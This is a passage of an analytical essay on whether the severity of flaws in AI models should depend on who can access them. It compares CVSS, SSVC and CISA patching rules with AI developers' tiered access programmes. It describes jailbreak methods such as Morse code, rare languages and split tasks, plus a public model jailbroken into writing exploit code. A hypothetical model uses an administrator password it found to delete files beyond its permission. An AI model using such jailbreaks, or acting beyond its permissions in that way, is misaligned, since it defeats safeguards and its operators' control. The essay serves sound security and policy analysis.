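# Should the severity of an AI model's flaw depend on who can reach the model?

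## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Companies find more security defects in their software than they can repair at once. According to Wixey's *Prioritizing patching*, a typical organisation can fix 15% of its open defects in a month. Security auditors therefore rank defects, partly by who can reach the affected program. In 2026, leading AI developers offered their strongest models to different groups of users on different terms. This raises the question of whether a dangerous flaw in a model matters less when only a few vetted people can use the model.

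MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of programming errors, describes a software flaw in a website that looks up domain names. A visitor types a name, and the program copies the text unchanged into a command for the server's operating system. An attacker can type a domain name, then a semicolon, then a command of their own. On a Unix system a semicolon separates commands, so the server runs both. In the catalogue's example the attacker's command only lists the files in a folder, but it could instead install a malicious program.

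The same entry includes an internal tool that administrators use to start a database backup. It has the same flaw as the website, pasting the user's text into a command without checking it, so an attacker can add an instruction to delete files. But because the backup tool runs with high privileges, the attacker's command does too, and a single attack through the tool may do more damage than one through the public form.

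An auditor who finds both in one company will still usually put the public form first, because anyone on the internet can try to attack it without an account. To attack the backup tool, someone must already be an administrator, steal an administrator's login, or break in another way. The tool is behind a trust boundary. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines this as a dividing line between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Designers often require a login to cross the boundary and treat data that crosses it as suspect.

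Exposure is who can reach the flawed program, from anyone on the internet to a few authorised staff. Severity is how much harm the flaw allows if somebody exploits it, in a stated or assumed setting. Urgency is how soon the company must deal with the flaw, given its severity and the chance that somebody will exploit it. By these definitions, the flaw in the backup tool may well be more severe than the one in the public form but less urgent.

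In practice, severity and exposure overlap, because the "stated or assumed setting" in which severity is judged can include exposure. Wixey explains that an organisation that puts a flawed component behind a password may lower its own severity score for the flaw, even though the published score stays the same. A low place on the list also doesn't mean that the auditor thinks the backup tool is safe. Microsoft says designers should challenge the assumption that all logged-in users mean well, and warns that attackers chain flaws together to move from one system to the next.

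### What a model is, and who can reach it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers train it instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They feed a network of simple connected units billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These learned numbers are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this first stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model, and can also alter it by training it further.

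This makes a model harder to repair than a web form. A programmer can fix the command flaw by changing the line that passes the visitor's text along unchecked. A model's weights contain no such line, so the developer has to retrain the model or add safeguards around it.

Developers build some safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or action, into a model's weights by training it to decline dangerous requests. They also run checks around the model, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless material and miss harmful material. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tunes them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

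A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of writing a request in Morse code, writing it in a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Many current models resist these tricks, but people keep finding new ones. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

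Most people who use a frontier model never get a copy of its weights. They reach the model through a website or through software that sends requests to servers the developer controls, and the weights stay on those servers. The developer can refuse a customer, monitor for abuse and change a safeguard for everyone at once. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A user who runs a downloaded copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

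A developer that controls the servers can also sort its users into access tiers. An access tier is a group of users who get a model with the same identity checks, safeguards and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes access controls as governing who can use a model, which capabilities they get and how the model may interact with outside systems. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two tiers under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, without the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI similarly gave cyber defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so that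 they could hunt for bugs and study malicious software.

The developer's own staff also have access. Internal use covers everything done with a model inside the company that built it, including training, testing and everyday staff work. It begins before any customer has the model.

### Three things that people call a model's flaw

A flaw in a program or a model is a defect that allows harm the makers meant to prevent. For a model, the defect may be in the safeguards around it. This definition covers three different findings.

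One kind of flaw is a gap in the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found such a gap in Fable 5 within days of its release. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. This kind of flaw most closely resembles the flawed web form, because someone discovers an input that an existing check misses, and nothing bad happens until a person sends that input. Such a gap allows misuse, meaning harm that a person does through a model.

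A model's disposition is what it tends to do of its own accord in a given kind of situation, and a dangerous disposition can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a company asks a model to free up space on a server, and the model, lacking permission to delete certain files, finds an administrator's password in an old log and uses it. Nobody tricked the model into doing this or wanted it to. Unauthorised action is harm from a model that acts beyond what anyone asked or allowed. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term misalignment for a model's tendency to act against what people intend or value. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for this kind of behaviour and for willingness to help users do harm, and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because the two are the same underlying model.

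The remaining kind is a dangerous capability that should not be available. A capability is what a model can do when nothing restricts it, and developers do not always plan for every capability their models have. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. Its strongest models did better than specialised protein models, though it had not explicitly trained them for the task. The company noted that the same ability could help a malicious user design a dangerous virus.

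"Flaw" is an awkward word for a model's skill at breaking into software, because nothing has malfunctioned. The skill is a flaw only relative to the people the makers meant to keep it from. It is a hazard in a public chatbot, but a cyber defender applies for the restricted version to get it.

The kinds also combine. The severity of a jailbreak depends largely on the model's capability, because a gap in a weak model's safeguards gives an attacker little that they could not find elsewhere.

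### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for treating models as auditors treat software runs as follows.

1. In software, exposure rightly affects how seriously people treat a flaw.
2. An access tier limits who can reach a model, as a network boundary limits who can reach a program.
3. Harm from a model's flaw comes through the people who can reach the model.
4. So the severity of a model's flaw should depend on the tier in which the flaw appears.

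Few auditors would dispute that exposure affects how seriously to take a software flaw, but "how seriously" could refer to urgency or severity. If exposure should change only the order of repairs, the comparison with software supports at most a conclusion about the urgency of a model's flaw, and a conclusion about its severity needs a further reason. If exposure belongs in the severity rating itself, as it does when an organisation rescores a flaw that sits behind a password, much less argument is needed to reach a conclusion about severity in models.

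Access tiers resemble network boundaries in that somebody checks who is asking, turns most people away and can withdraw permission later. But moving a web form behind a login does not change the program, whereas a developer that admits a user to a restricted tier often removes safeguards at the same time. Mythos 5 has far fewer users than Fable 5, but each of them can do more with the model in a cyberattack. Whether the total danger is lower depends on which difference is larger and on how good the vetting is. The tier also controls access only to the service, so it would not stop anyone who got hold of the weights.

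The premise that harm comes through the people with access is plainly true of a jailbreak, which does nothing until someone types it, but less obviously true of a disposition. Someone defending the premise could answer that a model acts only where a person has set it to work, so fewer users means fewer occasions for trouble, and that vetted professionals are more likely to notice when something goes wrong. But a small number of users does not by itself limit the damage the model can do. The organisations in a restricted tier may be the ones that run power grids or write widely used software, and they may give the model deeper access to their systems than a member of the public could.

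### What depends on the answer

Repairs draw on the same limited staff. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Repairs can also inconvenience users. The classifier that the company later added to stop the technique in the Amazon report flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A rule that rates a flaw as less severe because it appears in a restricted tier would shift effort towards the public model. That is sensible if restricted access reduces the harm, but otherwise it would delay repairs to the version with the fewest safeguards. The industry had no common rule in mid-2026. Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to tackle first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft,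 Google and other partners.

The rating also determines who is told about a flaw. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it identifies "significant" jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. If restricting access to a tier lowers the rating of its flaws, a flaw there could fall below the threshold for notice even though the tier's users defend critical infrastructure. Outside researchers mostly see the public version. Anthropic invited them to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the reporting programme it opened that summer, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

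The largest consequence is withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. It disputed that the finding was serious, reporting that in its own tests several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, took the order as a sign that decisions about access to frontier AI were becoming a matter of national security.

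The jailbreak got past safeguards on the public model, Fable 5. Mythos 5 users had nothing to gain from the technique because their model came without the cybersecurity safeguards by design, yet they lost access on the same day as everyone else. The government did distinguish between the tiers when it let access resume. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with the new classifier.

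## How software security separates severity from urgency

Most published severity ratings for software flaws come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few facts about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS. The system's designers made the rating depend partly on who can reach the flaw, but warned people not to rely on the rating alone when deciding what to repair.

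The maker of a product usually publishes a base score for each flaw, which covers the features of the flaw that stay the same over time and across customers. An analyst works out the score from the flaw's impact and exploitability, assuming the worst harm that could reasonably follow. Impact is how much secret information a successful attacker can read, how much data they can alter, and how far they can disable the system. Exploitability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as a place to attack from, an account with certain privileges, or another person's unwitting help.

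The base score therefore accounts for exposure through the attacker's position and privileges. A flaw gets the highest value for position if someone can attack it from a distant network, and the lowest if they have to touch the machine. FIRST reasons that more people could attack a program across a network than could physically reach a device. Analysts separately score the damage that one attacker could do.

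The base score does not reflect where a particular customer runs the program. In version 3.1 of the method, an analyst gives a flaw the "Network" value even if an attacker would have to be inside a company's own network to use it. A customer can account for its own circumstances by calculating an environmental score, replacing the published values with ones that fit its systems. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the example of a flaw in the database program MySQL with a base score of 6.4. A customer that is highly confident that its copy runs on a secure network, unreachable from the internet, may change the attacker's position from "Network" to "Adjacent", which lowers the score to 5.4. The score can also go up, for instance if a product normally requires an administrator's login for some function but the customer has set it up to require no login.

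### The web form's score, step by step

The command flaw in the domain-lookup website shows how much these adjustments can do. Suppose that it gives an attacker full control of the server and that the harm stays within that server. In version 3.1 each fact about the flaw has a number, and the analyst combines the numbers into two terms:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × position × complexity × privileges × user interaction

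C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high loss scores 0.56, so full control, which means a high loss of all three, gives an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. Anyone on the internet can reach the form, so the attacker's position scores 0.85. The attack is simple (0.77), needs no privileges (0.85) and needs no help from another user (0.85). Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The analyst adds impact and exploitability and rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.8 out of 10.

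Now suppose the company moves the form to an internal network and puts it behind a login. The value for position falls to 0.62. The value for privileges falls to 0.62 if an ordinary account is enough, and to 0.27 if only administrators can log in.

| Who can reach the form | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet, without an account | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
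| People on the internal network with an ordinary account | 5.87 | 2.07 | 8.0 | High |
| People on the internal network with an administrator's account | 5.87 | 0.90 | 6.8 | Medium |

The published base score remains 9.8, and the 8.0 and 6.8 are environmental scores for this company only. Exposure alone lowers the flaw's rating from critical to medium, although a successful attacker gets the same control of the server in every row.

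If severity means how much harm a flaw allows once exploited, only the impact term measures it. FIRST uses "severity" for the sum of both terms, so a lower CVSS score need not mean less harm. The sum can even rank a less harmful flaw above a more harmful one. For example, a flaw in another public web form might let an attacker read a little private data, alter a little and slow the site down. Each of these low losses counts as 0.22, which gives an impact of 3.37. Because anyone can attack the form, the flaw scores 7.3, higher than a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole server but requires an administrator's login.

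An organisation can also lower the impact term if it has less to lose. If losing the public server's confidentiality, integrity or availability would have only a limited effect on the organisation, its analyst may halve the values for all three. The impact then falls from 5.87 to 4.02 and the score from 9.8 to 8.0. The important server got the same score when the company moved it behind an ordinary login. Someone who sees only "8.0" can't tell an important server with restricted access from an unimportant one on the open internet. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the values behind it too, so a careful reader can tell the two apart.

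The constants in the formula come from expert judgement. A FIRST working group sorted real flaws into low, medium, high and critical severity, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the constants until the formula reproduced the sorting to within half a point. As FIRST describes it, the procedure did not involve counting attacks. So the gap between 9.8 and 6.8 reflects what experts thought of such flaws, and doesn't measure how much less often attackers use the ones that require a login.

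In the 2019 guide, FIRST reported concerns that people were using the base score where they needed a full risk assessment. It wrote that CVSS measures severity and that a risk assessment should also consider exposure and threat. Some rules still use the score as a cutoff. According to the guide, merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. The web form would fail at any of its three scores, so a merchant would have to repair it even if it were behind an administrator's login.

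The current version of the method is 4.0, released on 1 November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) keeps position and privileges in the base score but says each number should be labelled with what went into it. CVSS-B is a base score alone, CVSS-BE also reflects one organisation's environment, and CVSS-BTE adds current threats, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw. Analysts now rate harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems, which can include harm to human safety. The new version also clarifies that needing an account generally does not count as a privilege requirement if attackers can simply sign up for one. Version 4.0 replaced the two-term sum with a ranking of groups of similar flaws, so the arithmetic above applies only to 3.1.

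Commercial code auditors can rate a flaw's severity separately from how hard it is to exploit. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm that publishes many of its audits, gives each finding one rating for severity and another for difficulty. It rates difficulty as high if an attacker needs privileged access, complex technical knowledge or some further weakness. Under this scheme, a serious flaw in a public web form would probably get high severity and low difficulty, while one in an administrators' backup tool would probably get high severity and high difficulty. The client learns that both flaws are serious and that the first is much easier to exploit.

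### Deadlines without a score

Other schemes replace the number with a short series of questions about a flaw, and the answers determine what an organisation should do. One example is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). In the version for organisations that run software, one question is about exposure, which has three levels. It is "small" for a program on one machine or a tightly controlled network, "controlled" for a networked service with some limits on access, and "open" for a service on the internet or another network where the owner cannot realistically restrict access. The organisation also considers whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and what harm would follow. It then defers the repair, schedules it, brings it forward or does it immediately.

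In June 2026 the US government made a similar method compulsory for its civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of those agencies' networks. An agency sets the deadline for each repair by answering four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited?
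- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Does a successful attacker get partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw in the public CVE list. Agencies must answer the exposure question themselves, because the answer depends on where they run the program. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines a publicly exposed system as one that unauthenticated or untrusted parties can reach over a public network, wherever the system is located. It also gives the deadline for each of the sixteen combinations of answers, which pair up as follows.

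| Known to be exploited | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not publicly exposed | Deadline if publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
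| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Public exposure shortens the deadline in six of the eight rows. It makes no difference in the bottom row, where attackers are already exploiting a flaw that they can automate and that gives them total control. The amount of control an attacker would gain affects the deadline less often. If nobody is known to have exploited a flaw and the public cannot reach the system, an agency gets the same deadline for partial control as for total control.

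Suppose the web form and the backup tool were commercial products with CVE numbers, and nobody had yet exploited either. The form's flaw is exposed, is easy to automate and gives total control, so an agency would have three days to fix it. The backup tool's flaw also gives total control, but it is not exposed, and it is hard to automate because an attacker needs an administrator's login. The fix could wait for the next major upgrade. If CISA learned that attackers had begun to exploit this flaw somewhere, the deadline would become 14 days. The agency would record the same technical impact for both flaws throughout.

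Exposure was part of the federal rules before 2026. CISA's *BOD 19-02*, issued in 2019, covered only systems reachable from the internet, and gave agencies 15 days to repair flaws labelled critical under CVSS and 30 days for those labelled high. CISA added its catalogue of exploited flaws, with separate deadlines, in 2021. The 2026 order replaced both schemes and ended the requirement to use CVSS. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that CISA's reason was that a severity label alone does not determine what to fix first. In September CISA also stopped issuing its weekly bulletin of new flaws. Kovacs (2026) linked this change to the new order in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*.

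The other reason was that defenders already had more repairs than they could keep up with, and CISA expects attackers to use AI to exploit flaws sooner after a repair becomes available. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. CISA tried its new rules on the flaws at one large agency and found that 1% would fall under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

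Deadlines from later in 2026 show how the rules work in practice. In August, according to ComplianceHub, CISA gave agencies three days to repair a flaw in SQL Server, a Microsoft database product that attackers can reach over the internet where agencies have left it exposed. It gave them two weeks to repair a flaw in libuser, a Linux component, which attackers can use only after they have got into the machine. Attackers had exploited both flaws. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in October agencies had to act within days on flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password.

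Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting all the deadlines, and some specialists doubt that they can. Tod Beardsley, who once ran the catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and found no guidance on flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them or flaws that have no fix yet. Neither critic objected to treating exposed systems as more urgent.

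### How well scores and exposure predict attacks

Research on CVSS supports the decision to stop setting deadlines by score. In 2014 Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci published a study that used medicine's case-control design, which compares patients with similar healthy people. Their cases were flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks, and their controls were comparable flaws from other databases. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was equivalent to choosing flaws at random. Published attack code was a better guide, and the sale of an exploit on the black market was better still.

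CVSS does slightly better in later figures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, as Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* explains. In October 2023 the maintainers of EPSS took almost 140,000 published flaws and recorded which ones attackers tried to exploit over the following month. Repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed 82% of the attacked flaws, but it would have meant repairing 57% of all flaws, and only about 4% of those repaired were attacked. Repairing the flaws to which EPSS gave at least a 10% chance of exploitation would have fixed 63% of the attacked flaws with less than a twentieth as many repairs.

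These results do not directly test the effect of exposure, because a base score or an EPSS estimate is the same for every copy of a program, whether it runs on a public website or in a locked room. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare how often attackers use the same flaw in exposed and internal systems. CISA's figures from the large agency don't make that comparison either. They show how much work the rules would save, but not how many of the deferred flaws attackers would have used.

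The case for considering exposure rests more on how break-ins happen. CISA acknowledged that it had prioritized the edge of the network and had not demanded the same urgency inside. In an explanation quoted by Help Net Security, the agency said that intruders often compromise the core of a network through valid logins and badly chosen settings, and that product flaws are not their main route. It recommended segmenting networks, tightening settings and using phishing-resistant logins. The quoted explanation gives no rates, but it comes from an agency that deals with break-ins, and it offers a reason to expect that an internal flaw will take longer to be exploited.

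An organisation can also know in advance whether a system is exposed. Proof that attackers are using a flaw is available only after they have started, and CISA needs time to add the flaw to its catalogue. In the meantime, the fact that anyone on the internet can reach the system is one of the few warnings the organisation has.

### Chains, insiders and programs that move

Ranking flaws by exposure can go wrong when attackers combine them. In an example from FIRST, one flaw lets a remote attacker without an account run code on a machine, with limited effects, if a user there takes some action. It scores 6.3 under the version 3.1 formula. A second flaw, which scores 7.8, gives full control to an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker who uses the first flaw to get in and the second to take over gains full control without needing an account. FIRST lets analysts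 score the whole chain by combining the first flaw's exploitability with the second's impact, which gives 8.8.

An auditor who postponed repairing the internal flaw because no outsider could reach it would have misjudged the danger. The same objection applies to the federal rules, because none of their four questions covers whether an attacker could combine the flaw with others. The usual reply, that the exposed flaw should still be repaired first because this breaks the chain, is good when defenders know all the ways in. They rarely do, and an attacker can get in with a stolen password just as well as through a flaw.

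Chaining an entry flaw to an internal flaw, though, does not increase the harm the internal flaw allows. The internal flaw already gave full control of the machine, and the entry flaw only lets more people use it. The possibility of chains is therefore a reason to count indirect routes when estimating exposure. It is also a reason not to lower an internal flaw's severity, since the auditor needs to know what an attacker who reached it would gain.

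An insider can exploit an internal flaw without first chaining it to another flaw to get into the network. Under the federal definition, a system is exposed only if untrusted or unauthenticated parties can reach it over a public network, so a dishonest employee's access to the internal network doesn't make a system exposed. Neither does the access of an outsider who has stolen an employee's login and is already inside, although CISA says that intruders often use valid credentials. Defenders of the rules can reply that such people are few compared with everyone on the internet, and that an organisation can monitor and limit its own accounts. These points justify a later deadline for the internal flaw, provided the organisation does monitor its accounts.

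The access insiders already have can also affect severity itself. FIRST tells analysts to count only what an attacker gains from a flaw. If someone could already read a file and the flaw lets them change it, the analyst counts only the change. If a flaw in a server's backup tool lets its users delete files, an administrator who is already allowed to delete every file gains little, while a junior operator who may only start backups gains a great deal. The harm a flaw adds therefore depends partly on what the people with access were already allowed to do, and it can be almost nothing if all of them already had that power.

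A flaw can also do more harm when the attacker already has access to the machine. In one example from the FIRST guide, a web server reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends a simple request. The analyst counts only the loss of the secret, because nothing shows that an outsider could use the password anywhere. In another, an operating system reveals the same kind of password to an ordinary user of the machine, and the analyst assumes that the user can log in with it and take control. The internal flaw scores higher, 7.8 against 7.5, even though far fewer people can reach it.

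Exposure can change after an auditor has written the report. A company may open an internal tool to its suppliers, or a firewall mistake may expose it to the internet. Under the federal rules, agencies have 60 days to fix an automatable flaw that gives total control and that nobody has yet exploited if the system is internal, but only 3 days if it is public. A routine repair can therefore become urgent without any change to the code. CISA (2026) requires agencies to identify and tag their publicly exposed systems and to confirm their exposed internet addresses and domain names every quarter, but a mistake made the day after a check could still go unnoticed for months.

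An organisation can cope with such changes more easily if it has recorded severity separately. An auditor who wrote down "total control, administrators only" can work out the new deadline as soon as other people can reach the flaw. If the record says only "medium", the auditor has to investigate the flaw again, or may leave it at the bottom of the list because nobody remembers that the rating depended on a login. The problem is greatest for makers of software that many other products build on, and FIRST tells analysts to score a shared library for the worst setting in which someone might reasonably use it.

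Software practice therefore supports the first premise of the argument as a claim about urgency, but its support for a claim about severity is much weaker. It makes sense to consider who can reach a flaw when deciding how soon to repair it, and CISA bases its deadlines partly on that. CVSS scores also fall when fewer people can reach a flaw, but mostly because FIRST counts both the ease of an attack and the size of the harm as severity. Access changes the harm itself in fewer cases, when the people who can reach the flaw already hold the power it would give them, or can do more with what it reveals. Anyone who wants to rate a model's flaw as less severe because it appears in a restricted tier would have to show that something similar is true of the people in that tier.

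## What an access tier changes about a model

People in a restricted tier already have some of the power that a flaw in the public model would give them, because the developer grants it on admission. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes and grant most of this access for cybersecurity, where defenders often have to attack a system to find out whether it is safe. Both companies changed their tiers several times in 2026.

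### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access that the company offered in May. By default, users of its general model, GPT-5.5, got the standard safeguards. Users whom OpenAI had vetted for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme got the same model with fewer refusals from its classifiers, so that they could look for vulnerabilities, take apart malware and check that fixes worked. The safeguards still blocked them from stealing login details, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

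The third level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI offered it as a limited preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, with stronger identity checks and tighter control of their accounts. OpenAI trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

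In August OpenAI reorganised this access under the name Daybreak. The Daybreak Blue tier offers general-purpose models with relaxed safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%.

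Blue access removed the checks that ran around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them. OpenAI trained a different model for the Red tier. So a developer can relax safeguards either around the model or in its weights, and a user in a higher tier may be using different weights from everyone else.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned to let a small group of testers do advanced cybersecurity work with the model before Blue users could. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported in September that a limited set of Daybreak organisations would get the model a few days before paying customers. By the end of November, OpenAI had relaxed Astra's safeguards for organisations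 with Red approval, but for Blue users only if they worked inside such an organisation. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, users needed Red approval.

Blue approval still relaxed the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but had no effect on GPT-6.2 Sol. Someone who reports a flaw "in the Blue tier" therefore has to say which model they mean.

Individuals and organisations can both apply for Blue. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they need further approval to use the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI considers who the applicants are, what they want to do and whether they can strengthen security more widely. Paying for the service does not guarantee approval. An approved organisation has to switch on the relaxed safeguards for particular staff or projects, and it is not allowed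 to pass its access on to its customers.

OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse. When it assesses an account as higher risk, it makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitoring systems more context. In effect, these users are in a tier below the general public.

### Anthropic's tiers

The public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but when Fable's classifiers caught a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The public was therefore already using the restricted model for most purposes.

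Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But the line between the tiers moved. Early tests showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, although Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Some people who needed special access in October may no longer need it.

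Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April for organisations that secure critical software, and at first only the project's partners could use a Mythos model. In October Anthropic opened Mythos to a wider group of applicants, as its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for the programme's three current tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Approved users | Target time for review |
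|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

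An individual applicant must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and describes its security work. For Red Team Access it also needs evidence of experience, such as a testing accreditation. It must attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

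Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and its staff review alerts from automated checks. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices.

The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A penetration tester with Red Team Access is no freer than a member of the public to ask about research biology, for which Anthropic runs a separate programme. Users therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of trust, and a flaw could appear in a restricted tier for one subject and a public tier for another.

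### When the same output is a flaw and a service

OpenAI published examples of how its tiers respond to the same request. In one, a user asks for working code that demonstrates a publicly known vulnerability. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. It writes the code for a verified defender. The user then asks to try the code on a live target. GPT-5.5 refuses even for the verified defender, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the live test and tries it out on a local test service.

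The demonstration code is evidence of a flaw when the default version produces it, because OpenAI meant to withhold it there, but a verified defender who gets the same code is getting the intended service. The live test is a failure if that defender gets it, and intended for someone with GPT-5.5-Cyber. In cases like these, the tier determines whether there is any flaw to rate for severity.

A jailbreak that produces exploit code gives nothing new to a penetration tester who can already get the code by asking, just as a flaw that lets users delete files gives little to an administrator who may already delete every file. This is the best support so far for considering the access tier when rating severity.

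But it covers only the powers that the tier already grants. The highest tiers keep safeguards against some of the worst uses, such as extortion and mass destruction of data. If a jailbreak unlocked one of those uses for someone with Red Team Access, they would gain an ability that Anthropic meant nobody to have, and they could combine it with the exploits and attack tools that the tier already allows. A member of the public with the same jailbreak would still have to get past Fable's other blocks. The restricted tier may have fewer kinds of flaw than the public one, but those it has could be worse.

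Even within one tier, the same answer can help one user test a system legitimately and help another do harm. The user in OpenAI's example names a live target but gives no proof of permission to test it. Assurance that the test is authorized has to come from outside the conversation, through OpenAI's vetting and the user's promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. A tester who lies about having permission could get the same help as an honest one.

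### Where authorisation decides

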